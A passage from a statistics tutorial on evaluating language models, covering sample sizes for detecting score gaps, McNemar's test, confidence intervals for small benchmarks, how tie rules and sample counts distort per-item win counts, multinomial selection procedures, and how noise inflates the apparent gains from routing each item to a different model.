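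Miller gives this formula for language model evaluations and uses it to suggest that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. In the example behind that advice, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, but the correct number is 727 because of an arithmetic error. The example assumes that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5 between models, so the variance of the difference is 1/12, not 1/9. It also assumes no prediction noise. In the running example, detecting a 3-point gap takes 2,006 items with one sample per cell and 698 with four, so whether 1,000 questions are enough depends on the number of samples per cell.

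An evaluator can estimate V from a pilot or from earlier results on the same benchmark. For a quick first estimate with one sample per cell, Wang's rule is that V is close to p(1 − p) when two models have similar accuracy p. Planners sometimes mistakenly count answers as items. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI edits to large files of R code, describes one such case. The original calculation called for 55 to 92 pairs of results per model, and the planners settled on two runs of each of 36 tasks, or 72 pairs. But power depended mainly on the 36 tasks, "which no calculation sized". The study later ran each task 13 times, for 468 pairs per model. For the model and outcome where runs of the same task were most alike, those pairs gave only as much information as about 38 independent ones.

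A team that only wants to pick the better candidate needs fewer than N* items, the number needed for a convincing test. If A truly leads by δ and the team has N* items, A will have the higher observed score about 99.7% of the time, but its lead will be statistically significant only 80% of the time.

### McNemar's test and tied items

With one sample per cell, an item has four possible outcomes: both candidates are right, both are wrong, only A is right, or only B is right. Let b be the number of items that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right. A's lead in accuracy is (b − c)/N. If the candidates are equally accurate, an item on which they differ is equally likely to favor either one, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether b is surprisingly far from half of b + c. For large counts, the z-score is

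z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Suppose A alone is right on 20 of 200 items and B alone is right on 12. A leads by 4 points, and z is 8/√32, or 1.41, which gives a p-value of 0.16. The exact probability that 32 fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 20 to 12 is 0.22. Neither probability is low enough to declare A better, and the 95% confidence interval for A's lead, −1.5 to 9.5 points, includes zero.

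The other 168 items are ties and do not affect the z-score. If A had won 20 items and B 12 in a test of 20,000 items, the p-value would be the same, but A's lead would be only 0.04 percentage points. Tied items give no evidence about which candidate is better, but they limit how large the difference can be. A tie also does not show that the candidates are equally good at an item. If A solves an item 90% of the time and B solves it 50% of the time, one answer from each will tie half the time.

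The share of items on which two candidates differ, d, also determines how small a gap the test can detect. With one sample per cell, V equals d minus the squared gap, so for small gaps N* is about 7.85 × d/δ². The strategies in the running example would differ on about 46 of 200 items, more than the 32 in the case above, so a test of the same size would be less sensitive. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) reports that adding evidence to a model's input changed whether its answer was right on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions about long videos, while changing the choice of video frames did so more often. A 3.0-point gain from the added evidence was therefore a stronger sign of improvement than a 3.5-point gain from frame selection on the same number of questions.

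*PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, publishes the smallest detectable difference for its leaderboard at a stricter 1% significance level. Its five best systems differ on an average of 3.6% of the 322 items, which gives a smallest detectable difference of 3.6 points, more than the largest gap between them (2.8 points). For one language, with about 26 items, two systems that differ on a quarter of the items would need a gap of 34 points, so *PolyRoute* does not rank systems by language. That gap is impossible, because a gap can never exceed the share of items on which two systems differ, in this case 25%. The normal approximation is therefore not valid here, and the test has almost no chance of detecting a difference.

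With so few differing items, it is better to calculate power directly from the coin tosses. If all the differing items favor one candidate, five give an exact p-value of 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so a significant result takes at least six. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) applied this to an evaluation of language model agents on 60 tasks. If a new controller fixed 5% of tasks and broke none, the test would detect the improvement only 7.9% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take 157 tasks.

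The exact test is also somewhat too strict. If A had won 22 of the 32 differing items, the normal approximation would give a p-value of 0.034 and the exact test 0.0501. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found that exact tests are too conservative, while the normal approximation often produces more false positives than it should. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.035 here.

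### The resolution ratio

A reader can also use the formula to check whether a published leaderboard's test was large enough to detect the gap it shows. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) proposes reporting the ratio q = N/N*, where N* is the number of items needed to detect the observed gap with 80% power. The paper calls a gap resolved if q is at least 1.

For the running example, the ratios are as follows:

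| Comparison | Observed gap, in points | p-value | N* for a gap of that size | q = 200/N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.5 | 0.45 | 2,791 | 0.07 |
| A and C | 3.0 | 0.13 | 698 | 0.29 |
| A and D | 4.0 | 0.046 | 393 | 0.51 |
| A and E | 8.0 | 0.00006 | 99 | 2.0 |

These are four separate tests, with no correction for having five candidates. A's lead over D is barely significant, but the team would need about twice its 200 items to detect a true gap of that size reliably.

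Kotawala calculated q for five open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on four tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard v1, a public ranking. Of the 40 comparisons, 11 were unresolved. These were all seven with gaps of 2 points or less and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. All 23 comparisons with larger gaps were resolved.

One of the seven closest pairs was Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending for a passage. Gemma led by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. Only Gemma was right on 295 of them, and only Llama was right on 249. The p-value is 0.049 with the normal approximation and 0.054 with the exact test, so the difference is significant at the 0.05 level only with the approximation. The required number of questions, N*, is 20,255, about twice the size of the benchmark.

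On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with 12,032 questions, Kotawala compared each of the top ten models with the next one down. Four of the nine gaps were unresolved, and correcting for similar results within each of 14 subjects raised that number to six. For the fourth and fifth models, which were 6.6 points apart, the correction raised N* from 433 questions to 13,621 because their gap varied widely between subjects.

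This correction treats the 14 subjects as a random sample from many possible ones, which suits a claim about other subjects. It may not suit a claim about questions with the same mix of subjects, as *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* shows. In one experiment, each test drew problems from 12 of 35 combinations of math subject and difficulty, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time. When every test had the same mix, they contained it 99% of the time. For a user who cares about MMLU-Pro's own mix of subjects, four unresolved gaps is the better count.

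### A calculator error that halves the sample

Kotawala also describes an easy mistake in calculating N*. Suppose one model is right 65% of the time and another 60%, and their results have a correlation of 0.30 across questions. The variance of the paired difference is 0.327, so detecting the 5-point gap with 80% power takes 1,028 questions. A user whose calculator handles only unpaired comparisons might multiply its answer by 1 − 0.30 to account for pairing. If the calculator returns 736, that gives 515 questions, about half the correct number, and the test would have only about 51% power.

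The error comes from counting the variance of one model instead of two. Without pairing, the same formula requires 1,468 questions per model, so 736 is roughly enough to compare one model with a fixed, known score. Kotawala lists 736 as the output of three common tools: Cohen's 1988 textbook formula, G*Power and R's pwr package. The statsmodels package returns 1,471, which leads to nearly the right answer. Results may depend on which function the user calls, so entering this example is a useful check before trusting a calculator. Kotawala did not establish how often the mistake occurs in published evaluations.

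### The objection to using the observed gap

Statisticians have long warned against calculating power from an observed result. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show that this "observed power" only restates the p-value. A p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of about 50%, and a larger p-value always gives a lower one. Among nonsignificant results, observed power is therefore highest for those closest to significance, which are the strongest evidence that a difference exists. Researchers had been mistaken to treat high observed power as a sign that a nonsignificant result supported the absence of a difference.

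Kotawala replies that q is a guide to designing benchmarks and does not show whether a particular ranking is true, and concedes that, for one pair, q adds no information to the p-value. Because q is the squared z-score divided by 7.85, a gap is resolved when its z-score is at least 2.80, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. The 11 unresolved comparisons are therefore those with p-values above 0.005. One of the four unresolved gaps on MMLU-Pro had a p-value of 0.007, which most researchers would call clearly significant.

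The reply is convincing for a benchmark designer who chooses δ in advance, but less so when N* is calculated from the observed gap, which may be mostly noise. On Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, Mistral-7B alone was right on 121 questions and Llama-3-8B alone on 120, which gives an N* of about 2.4 million. If Mistral alone had been right on one more question, N* would fall to about 600,000. It is better to calculate N* from the difference that matters to the user, because that difference does not vary with chance in the test results.

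Hoenig and Heisey raise a similar objection to using the smallest detectable difference as an upper limit on the true one. A's 3-point lead over C is not significant, and the test had 80% power to detect a gap of 5.6 points. The true gap could still be 5.6 points or more, because the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.9 to 6.9 points.

They recommend looking at the interval instead. To show that two candidates are practically equivalent at the 5% level, an evaluator can check whether the 90% confidence interval for their gap lies entirely between −δ and δ. For A and B, this interval runs from −1.8 to 4.8 points. A team that sets δ at 5 points can conclude that the two strategies are equivalent, but a team that sets it at 2 points cannot tell whether they are. Even if the strategies were exactly equal, an evaluator would need about 1,713 items at K = 4 to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence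 within 2 points.

### Intervals for small benchmarks

All these calculations assume that a test's average score follows a normal curve. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this approximation for many independent results, but it can fail on a small test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked it on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger on smaller tests.

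The intervals are too narrow because the evaluator estimates both the score and its noise from the same few answers. A model that happens to get nearly everything right also appears to have almost no variance. If it answers all 20 questions correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. In a paired comparison, the interval for the gap between two models also has zero width if they have identical results on every question.

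Other methods avoid this problem. A Wilson interval contains every true accuracy for which the observed score would be within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error at that true accuracy. A Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal curve. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each accuracy was before the test, and updates it with the results. If every accuracy is equally plausible beforehand, the updated distribution after r right and w wrong answers is Beta(1 + r, 1 + w), and its middle 95% is the interval. For a 20-question test, the four methods give:

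| Method | 95% interval for 19 right | 95% interval for 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 85.4% to 104.6% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 76.4% to 99.1% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 75.1% to 99.9% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 76.2% to 98.8% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single model, because Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the observed questions, doesn't help when a model answers all 20 questions correctly, because every resample is also all correct and the interval has zero width. For two models tested on the same questions, the researchers recommend a Bayesian model that includes the correlation between their results. A simpler version takes random draws from each model's separate Beta distribution and computes the differences,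 but it ignores the pairing, so its intervals are usually wider.

Bowyer and colleagues reject any fixed number of questions above which the normal approximation is safe, despite the "few hundred" in their paper's full title. Their 92.5% is an average over true accuracies from 0% to 100%, and the approximation is worst near the two ends. In Kotawala's simulations of paired tests with 500 questions and accuracies from 50% to 90%, the normal version of McNemar's test had a false-positive rate within 1 percentage point of the intended 5%. The running example has 200 items and accuracies near 60%, so the normal approximation should be adequate. If the candidates differ on only eight of 200 items, the comparison needs the exact or mid-p test.

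The Beta formula assumes one answer per item, so its interval would be too narrow for A's 800 answers, which come from only 200 items.

### A Bayesian alternative to pass@k

Evaluators who draw several answers per item often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue that this measure makes rankings unstable, and propose a Bayesian estimate of average accuracy instead. With a uniform prior, the estimate for an item with r right answers in K samples is (r + 1)/(K + 2). The evaluator averages these estimates over items and uses a formula to calculate the uncertainty of the average. The method also handles graded answers, such as partly correct ones.

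With a uniform prior, this method always gives the same ranking as ordinary average accuracy. In the running example, A's score changes from 0.640 to 0.593 and B's from 0.625 to 0.583, so A's lead shrinks from 1.5 points to 1.0. The scores move toward one half because the prior adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every item, which is a large addition when each item has only four real answers. The adjusted score is therefore a poor estimate of a candidate's accuracy to publish. The method's practical benefit is that its uncertainty estimate stays above zero even when every answer is right.

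Hariri and colleagues tested how quickly different measures settled on a stable ranking of 11 models on four math competitions, with up to 80 samples per problem. Average accuracy needed about 27 samples per problem on one competition and 44 on another, while the best version of pass@k needed about 49 and 70. This advantage is partly due to the test's design, which treated the ranking by average accuracy after 80 samples as correct. Pass@k still suits a user who can check answers, but it is an inefficient measure for one who will take a single answer, since it is largely insensitive to whether a model solved a problem once or every time.

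The paper gives two rules for declaring a winner. One requires that the candidates' intervals do not overlap, and the other requires a large enough z-score for the difference between them. The z-score rule is the better choice because the overlap rule is much stricter. If both candidates have the same standard error, their 95% intervals separate only when the gap is 41% larger than a test of the difference would require, so detecting the same gap takes about twice as many samples.

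In a simulation in the paper, two artificial models had true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.13% on 30 problems. With 80 samples per problem, the better model ranked first 83.7% of the time. The typical z-score reached 1.645 at about 199 samples per problem and 1.96 at about 285. With 285 samples, a test at the 1.96 threshold would therefore detect the difference only about half the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 582 samples per problem.

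Even then, the result would apply only to those 30 problems, because this method's uncertainty includes prediction noise but not data noise. If the two models' true differences varied across problems as much as they do in the running example, the gap on a new set of 30 problems would have a standard error of at least 3.2 points, more than twice the 1.33-point difference.

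## Counting which candidate wins each item

A team can also compare strategies by counting the items on which each one has the highest observed score. A result such as "Strategy A wins 70 of 200 items" is easy to understand, but changing the rule for ties or the number of samples for each strategy on each item can change which strategy wins the most items.

### How noisy scores become wins

For each item, the evaluator awards a win to the candidate with the largest share of right answers, regardless of the size of the lead. With four samples per candidate on each item, scores of 3–2 and 4–0 both count as one win, although 3–2 is much weaker evidence. If two candidates each succeed half the time, a 3–2 result is 24 times as likely as a 4–0 result.

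Weaker candidates win many items by luck. Suppose A's success probability on an item is 0.7 and B's is 0.5. With four samples each, A scores higher 60% of the time, B scores higher 17% of the time, and they tie the rest of the time.

Ties are common even when candidates are unpredictable. With one sample each, two candidates that succeed half the time are both right on 25% of items and both wrong on another 25%, so they tie on 50%. With four samples each, a candidate gets 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 right answers with probabilities 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. The squares of these probabilities add up to 70/256, so the candidates tie on 27% of items. More samples reduce ties slowly, and ties are more frequent when both candidates usually succeed.

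| Samples per cell (K) | Ties if both succeed 50% of the time | Ties if both succeed 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 82% |
| 4 | 27% | 52% |
| 16 | 14% | 24% |

Most items on a test can be ties, as a simplified version of the running example shows. Suppose all five strategies always solve the same 88 of the 200 items, never solve another 32, and have an even chance of solving each of the other 80. Their average accuracy is then 0.64 and their prediction variance is 0.10, the same as Strategy A's in the example. With four samples per cell, any two strategies tie on all 120 predictable items and on about 22 of the others, or 71% of the test, so the count depends mostly on the tie rule.

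### Five ways to treat a tie

Suppose A has a success probability of 0.6 on every item, B has 0.5, and each answers once. Only A is right on 30% of items, only B is right on 20%, and they tie on the remaining 50%. The same results give very different win counts under different rules:

| Treatment of ties | Items A wins | Items B wins |
|---|---|---|
| First-listed candidate wins, with A listed first | 80% | 20% |
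| First-listed candidate wins, with B listed first | 30% | 70% |
| Tied candidates split the credit | 55% | 45% |
| A random tied candidate wins | 55% on average | 45% on average |
| The evaluator drops tied items | 60% | 40% |
| All tied candidates win | 80% | 70% |

The first rule is the worst, because the order of the columns can decide the result. An evaluator may use it by accident, since common functions for finding the largest number in a list, such as NumPy's argmax, pick the first if several are tied. Suppose three identical candidates each answer once and succeed half the time. The first wins 62.5% of items, because it wins whenever it is right (50%) and whenever all three are wrong (12.5%). The second wins only if it is right and the first is wrong (25%), and the third only if it is right and both others are wrong (12.5%). In the simplified version of the running example, the first-listed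 strategy would win about 147 of the 200 items and the last about 9, although all five are equally good.

Splitting the credit gives each of the three identical candidates a third of the items. For two candidates with one sample each, it also reproduces the gap in average accuracy. A gets 55% of the items and B gets 45%, a difference of 10 points, which matches the difference between their accuracies of 0.6 and 0.5.

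Breaking ties at random gives the same result on average as splitting the credit, but it adds noise. If two identical candidates each answer 200 items once and succeed half the time, the standard deviation of a candidate's total is 5 items with split credit and 7.1 with random tie-breaking. The evaluator would need twice as many items to get the same precision with random tie-breaking.

Dropping ties exaggerates the difference between candidates, turning a 10-point lead in accuracy into a 60–40 split of the untied items. The effect is larger when both candidates rarely fail. With success probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, the better candidate wins 67% of the untied items, but these are only 3% of the test. McNemar's test also ignores ties, but it measures the evidence that a difference exists, not its size.

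If all tied candidates win, their win percentages can add up to far more than 100. With one sample per cell, three identical candidates that succeed half the time would each win 62.5% of items. The ranking and the gaps between candidates still match those for observed accuracy in this case, because a candidate's total is its number of right answers plus the number of items that every candidate failed, and the second number is the same for everyone. With more samples per cell, the ranking and gaps may not match those for observed accuracy.

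*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) audited a rule for breaking ties between answer options, rather than between candidates. A model answers a multiple-choice question about a video several times, and its most frequent choice becomes the final answer. If options tie, the one that appeared first wins. With 16 answers per question, 49 of 1,837 questions ended in a tie, and an alphabetical rule would have picked a different option on 26 of them.

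The audit then checked whether the tie rule affected a conclusion. A weak second model had watched each video and chosen among the first model's answers, and it did worse than the simple vote. The study recalculated six such comparisons under three tie rules and two ways of scoring the second model's choices. The second model did significantly worse in all 36 results, but on one benchmark its deficit varied by up to 1.23 points. The study therefore does not rank deficits that differ by less than about 1.2 points.

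A tie rule is likely to matter more when counting wins among candidates than it did in the audit. Ties occurred on at most about 6% of questions in the audit, but on 71% of items for two strategies in the simplified example. A model's repeated answers also come in random order, so each tied option is equally likely to have appeared first. Candidates in a table keep the same order for every item, so a rule that picks the first one listed favors the same candidate each time.

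*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) also broke ties between answers in favor of the earliest one, a rule fixed before the evaluation. Anyone who counts wins among candidates should also fix a rule for ties in advance, because the choice of rule can reverse the result. Splitting credit among the tied candidates is safest when every tied item has to count.

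### The expected count changes with K

Suppose A succeeds 51% of the time on every item and B succeeds 50% of the time. With four samples per cell, A wins about 37% of items and B wins 35%. With 20,000 samples per cell, A wins about 98%. A's lead in average accuracy is 1 percentage point in both cases, but the second win count makes A seem overwhelmingly better.

More samples can also change which candidate wins more items. In the first section's example, X has a success probability of 0.72 on 80 items and 0.40 on the other 20, while Y has 0.70 on all 100. These are the expected results for different numbers of samples:

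| Samples per cell (K) | Items X wins | Items Y wins | Ties | Y's expected lead in average accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 24 | 56 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 32 | 40 | 28 | 4.4 |
| 16 | 38 | 49 | 13 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 47 | 48 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 67 | 32 | 1 | 4.4 |
| No limit | 80 | 20 | 0 | 4.4 |

With few samples, chance often hides X's 2-point lead on the 80 items, while Y's 30-point lead on the other 20 usually shows. As K grows, X wins more of the 80 items, and it overtakes Y at slightly more than 100 samples per cell. Two teams could test the same candidates on the same items, make no mistakes, and name different winners because one drew more samples per cell.

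The difference in average accuracy doesn't have this problem, because its expected value is the same for every K. Extra samples only reduce the noise. With unlimited K, the win count shows how often each candidate has the highest success probability. But a count based on four samples per cell is a biased estimate of that number, and adding items doesn't remove the bias, so Y would still win more items than X even with a million items like these.

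The number of items a candidate wins also depends on which other candidates are in the test. Suppose that, with many samples per cell, a step-by-step strategy wins 60 of 100 items against a strategy that asks for the answer directly. If a reworded step-by-step prompt with the same success probabilities is added, the two step-by-step prompts win about 30 items each, and the direct strategy comes first with 40. Vaidya and colleagues describe the same effect in votes among answers. If four valid answers each appear 15% of the time and one invalid answer appears 40% of the time, the invalid answer tends to win the vote even though 60% of the answers are valid.

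### When wins are the right measure

Wins are the right measure when the user benefits only from finishing first, as when a team enters one program in a competition that rewards only the top entry. They also suit comparisons in which a judge can pick the best of five summaries but cannot score them meaningfully. They are a poor measure when the size of a success matters, as with the inventory policy in the first section, which usually won but earned less on average.

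An evaluator can estimate each candidate's chance of finishing first by running a series of contests. In each contest, all candidates answer the same item, with one new sample each. The chance of winning a contest does not depend on how many are run, so the share of contests a candidate wins estimates a fixed probability. Using a new item for each contest keeps the contests independent.

Scoring answers only as right or wrong makes contests inefficient, because often several candidates are right or all are wrong. In the simplified version of the running example, exactly one of the five strategies would be right in only 12 or 13 of 200 contests.

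### How many contests to run

Statisticians call this problem multinomial selection. A multinomial experiment is a series of independent trials, each with one of several possible outcomes, and the aim is to find the most probable one. Here each trial is a contest between the candidates on one item, and the outcome is which candidate wins.

*A Single-sample multiple-decision procedure for selecting the multinomial event* (Bechhofer, Elmaghraby and Morse, 1957; journal version 1959) gives a method for selecting the candidate most likely to win a contest. The evaluator chooses a ratio, θ, and a probability, 1−α, then looks up the required number of contests in a table. After running them all, the evaluator selects the candidate with the most wins, breaking ties at random. This procedure selects the best candidate with probability at least 1−α if that candidate's chance of winning a contest is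 at least θ times that of the second-best candidate. The guarantee does not apply if the true ratio is smaller.

This indifference zone depends on θ, a ratio of winning chances, while δ is a difference in average accuracy. If θ is 1.4 and all candidates but the best are equally matched, the best of three wins 41% of contests and the others win 29% each. With 25 candidates, the best wins 5.5% and the others 3.9% each. A user who chooses θ should therefore check what winning chances it implies for the number of candidates in the test.

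The table has to allow for the hardest case in which the guarantee applies, which occurs when the best candidate is exactly θ times as likely to win as each rival (Jin, 2011, *Selecting the Most Probable Category*). With M candidates, the best then wins each contest with probability θ/(θ + M − 1), and each rival wins with probability 1/(θ + M − 1).

Jin's formula for the chance of a correct selection adds up the probabilities of all the results that put the best candidate on top. If s candidates share the top place, including the best, the formula counts only 1/s of that result's probability. *Comparing Systems, Continued*, a set of course notes on simulation, gives the example of a die with three red faces, two blue and one violet. In five rolls, red comes up more often than either other color 50% of the time. It ties for first another 20.8% of the time, always with one other color, and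 wins half of those ties when they are broken at random. The chance of correctly selecting red is therefore 60.4%.

For larger experiments, a normal curve gives a close approximation. The best candidate's expected lead over each rival has to be h standard deviations above zero, which gives

contests needed ≈ h² × [(θ + 1)(θ + M − 1)/(θ − 1)² − 1]

For a 95% chance of correct selection, h is about 1.64 with two candidates, 1.92 with three and 2.16 with five. h increases because the best candidate must finish ahead of every rival at once.

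| Ratio θ | Contests for 2 candidates | Contests for 3 candidates | Contests for 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 325 | 645 | 1,330 |
| 1.4 | 95 | 184 | 373 |
| 2.0 | 22 | 41 | 79 |

*Comparing Systems, Continued* uses a taste test of three colas as its example. For a 95% chance of choosing the best cola at a ratio of 1.4, the published table gives 186 contests and the approximation gives 184. With looser requirements, an 80% chance of choosing the best of three at a ratio of 1.5, Jin's exact calculation gives only 47.

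Small experiments are unreliable unless one candidate is far ahead. With three candidates and 20 contests, Jin's results give a 48% chance of picking the best one at a ratio of 1.2, 66% at 1.5 and 97% at 3.0, compared with 33% for guessing. If the five strategies in the running example met in 200 contests with one winner each, the team would be guaranteed a 95% chance of picking the best strategy only if the ratio were about 1.57 or more. In the hardest case at that ratio, the best strategy wins 28% of contests and the others win 18% each.

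### Ties within a contest

Candidates can tie in total wins after the last contest, in which case the random draw decides between them. They can also tie within a single contest, but Goldsman and colleagues describe the method assuming this never happens. That assumption is reasonable for profits measured to the cent, but not for answers that are either right or wrong.

Choosing a random winner for each tied contest keeps the method valid but makes it less efficient. In the earlier example with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, A would win 55% of contests and B 45%, a ratio of 1.22. An evaluator would need about 268 contests for a 95% chance of selecting A. Dropping ties raises the ratio to 1.5, so 65 contests with a winner are enough. Half the contests end in a tie, so getting 65 winners takes about 130 contests in all.

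With three or more candidates, counting only the contests that have a single winner measures each candidate's chance of being the only one right. In the first section's example from Corvelo Benz and colleagues, the most accurate of three models was the least likely to be the only one right. The leader on that measure was the only one right in 7.8% of contests and the runner-up in 7.2%, a ratio of 1.08. A 95% guarantee at that ratio would take about 3,400 contests with a single winner, or roughly 16,000 in total. For right-or-wrong answers, a test that large is worth running only if there is a good reason to want the candidate that is most often the only one right.

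### Stopping when one candidate is far enough ahead

A fixed number of contests is wasteful if one candidate quickly takes a large lead. The sequential version that Goldsman and colleagues describe, from a 1986 paper by Bechhofer and Goldsman, checks the totals after every contest. For each rival, the evaluator raises 1/θ to the power of the leader's lead over that rival, then adds up the results:

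Z = sum over rivals of (1/θ)^lead

The evaluator stops when Z is no greater than α/(1−α). For three candidates, a ratio of 1.4 and a probability of 95%, the limit is 0.053. The leader can win with a lead of 11 contests over both rivals, which makes Z 0.049. A lead of nine over one rival is also enough if the lead over the other is at least 17. The evaluator also stops after a maximum number of contests, taken from a published table, or when the runner-up could at best tie the leader in the remaining contests.

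A simpler rule, inverse sampling, stops when any candidate reaches a set number of wins. For three candidates, Jin compared this rule, with a target of eight wins, to a fixed test of 20 contests. At a ratio of 1.4, inverse sampling took 19.2 contests on average and was correct 60.7% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the fixed test. At a ratio of 1.8, it took an average of 17.3 contests, and both methods were correct about 79% of the time. The saving is modest, and running contests one at a time can take longer than running them together.

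Tollefson (2012) reports in *Optimal Randomized and Non-Randomized Procedures for Multinomial Selection Problems* that none of the rules published over the previous 50 years was optimal. Tollefson used linear programming, which optimizes a quantity under constraints, to find the rule that needs the fewest contests on average for a given maximum number. The best rule sometimes decides at random whether to stop. An evaluator can instead use a simpler rule that never does this, which performs almost as well, especially when the maximum number of contests is large.

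### Using every combination of answers

Using each sample in only one contest also wastes information. If two systems have each run 20 times, comparing every run of the first with every run of the second gives 400 contests instead of 20. With M systems and n runs of each, there are n^M combinations. In *Efficient multinomial selection in simulation*, Miller, Nelson and Reilly (1998) showed that counting wins over all these combinations gives a higher chance of correct selection than the 1959 method, or the same chance with fewer runs. They demonstrated this for particular small experiments and used an approximation for large ones, although Goldsman and colleagues describe the improvement as universal. *Estimating the probability that a simulated system will be the best* uses the same combinations to estimate every system's chance of winning.

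For language models, an evaluator should compare only answers to the same item, because otherwise one candidate's answer to an easy item could beat another's answer to a hard one. Suppose A gets three of four answers right on an item and B gets two. Of the 16 possible pairings, A alone is right in six, B alone is right in two, and the other eight are ties. A's net advantage is 4/16, or 0.25, which equals the difference between their scores of 0.75 and 0.5, whereas an ordinary win count would count the whole item as a win for A.

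Unlike the ordinary win count, this calculation has the same expected result for every K. When two candidates give right-or-wrong answers, it gives no information beyond average accuracy, because the net advantage equals the difference in their accuracy. It is more useful with several candidates. Five strategies with four samples each have 1,024 combinations of one sample per strategy for each item, but the evaluator can find the share in which only A is right by multiplying A's share of right answers by each rival's share of wrong ones.

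Suppose all five strategies succeed half the time on an item. When estimating A's chance of being the only one right, using every combination of answers gives a sampling variance 74% lower than using the same answers in four separate contests. But the 1,024 combinations are not independent, so the evaluator should still base the standard error on the 200 item averages.

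## Checking whether different items really have different best candidates

When an evaluator counts wins item by item, nearly every candidate wins some items, and chance alone can produce this pattern. In the running example, strategy E trails A by 8 points, but with four samples per cell it would still get the highest score on some of the 200 items. Developers often conclude from this pattern that no single strategy is best, and they may then build a router, a program that chooses a strategy or model for each item before any of them answers.

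### The case for choosing per item

In *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025) prompted models to solve logic puzzles with four strategies, such as making an assumption and tracing its consequences. Phi-4 solved 45.1% to 49.0% of the puzzles in one set, depending on the strategy, but at least one strategy gave the right answer on 82.9% of them. The researchers concluded that picking the best strategy for each puzzle would raise accuracy by up to 40 points.

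*An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) reports a similar result for systems that answer questions about long documents. Choosing the best of three systems for each question in hindsight would have raised accuracy from 62.7% to 75.2% on one benchmark and from 66.1% to 79.6% on another. According to the study, the systems succeed on different questions, but a fixed rule that chose a system by question type did not beat a single strong one.

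In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 33 models on 21 datasets and found different leaders in math, code and other fields. But several of the routers they tested, including a commercial one, did not reliably beat the best single model. The leading routers did about as well as a simple rule that uses the best model for each dataset, and all fell far short of choosing the best model for each question in hindsight. On 410 questions that at most three of 20 small models answered correctly, two leading routers picked a correct model only about 24% of the time. Li and colleagues see such misses as the main opportunity for better routers.

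These results all rest on the oracle gap, which is the apparent advantage of choosing the best candidate separately for each item over using one candidate for everything. In terms of true success probabilities, it is

oracle gap = (average over items of the highest success probability) − (highest average accuracy of any one candidate)

An evaluator has only observed scores to put into this formula, so the winner's curse inflates the highest score on every item.

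### How noise alone produces a gap

Suppose five identical strategies each succeed half the time on every item, and each answers every item four times. The highest of the five scores is 4 out of 4 on 28% of items, 3 out of 4 on 57%, and 2 out of 4 on nearly all the rest. This highest score averages 0.78, so someone who chose the top scorer on each item would report a gain of 28 percentage points over any single strategy, when the true gain is zero.

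As with win counts, adding items doesn't reduce this error, but adding samples per item does. The false gain is 47 points with one sample per cell, 14 with 16 samples and 7 with 64. The false gain also grows with the number of candidates. With four samples per cell, it is 14 points for two identical strategies and 43 for twenty. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* kept its comparison to three systems for this reason.

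The result from Zhang and colleagues could have a similar explanation. If four independent answers each have a 47% chance of being right, at least one will be right 92% of the time. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, which lowers that figure, so four answers from the same strategy might well have reached 82.9%. Zhang and colleagues also combined the four answers by voting and similar methods, which raised Phi-4's accuracy to as much as 57.3%, but a vote over four answers from one strategy might have achieved the same gain.

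Noise can also affect the data used to train a router. *Plan before Solving* (2025) describes a router for math problems that learns from four strategies, each run once per problem. A formula scores each run for correctness, quality and efficiency, and the top-scoring strategy is labeled best for that problem. An individual label may be mostly luck, though a router can average out some of this noise over many similar problems.

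### Two quantities called the oracle

Researchers use the word "oracle" for two different quantities. One is the score from choosing a single candidate per item with perfect knowledge of the success probabilities. The other is the chance that at least one candidate answers correctly when all of them try. If the candidates' answers are independent and p₁ to p_M are their success probabilities on an item, these are

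one choice per item = the largest of p₁, …, p_M

any candidate correct = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_M)

*How Much of the Routing Gap Is Real?* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of ten models that each solve a question 10% of the time. A router that picks one model can't do better than 10%, but at least one of the ten is right 65% of the time. To gain the other 55 points, a user would have to call all ten models and be able to recognize a right answer.

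Such a user may not need different models. On any item, M answers from the best candidate for that item are at least as likely to include a right one as one answer from each of M candidates.

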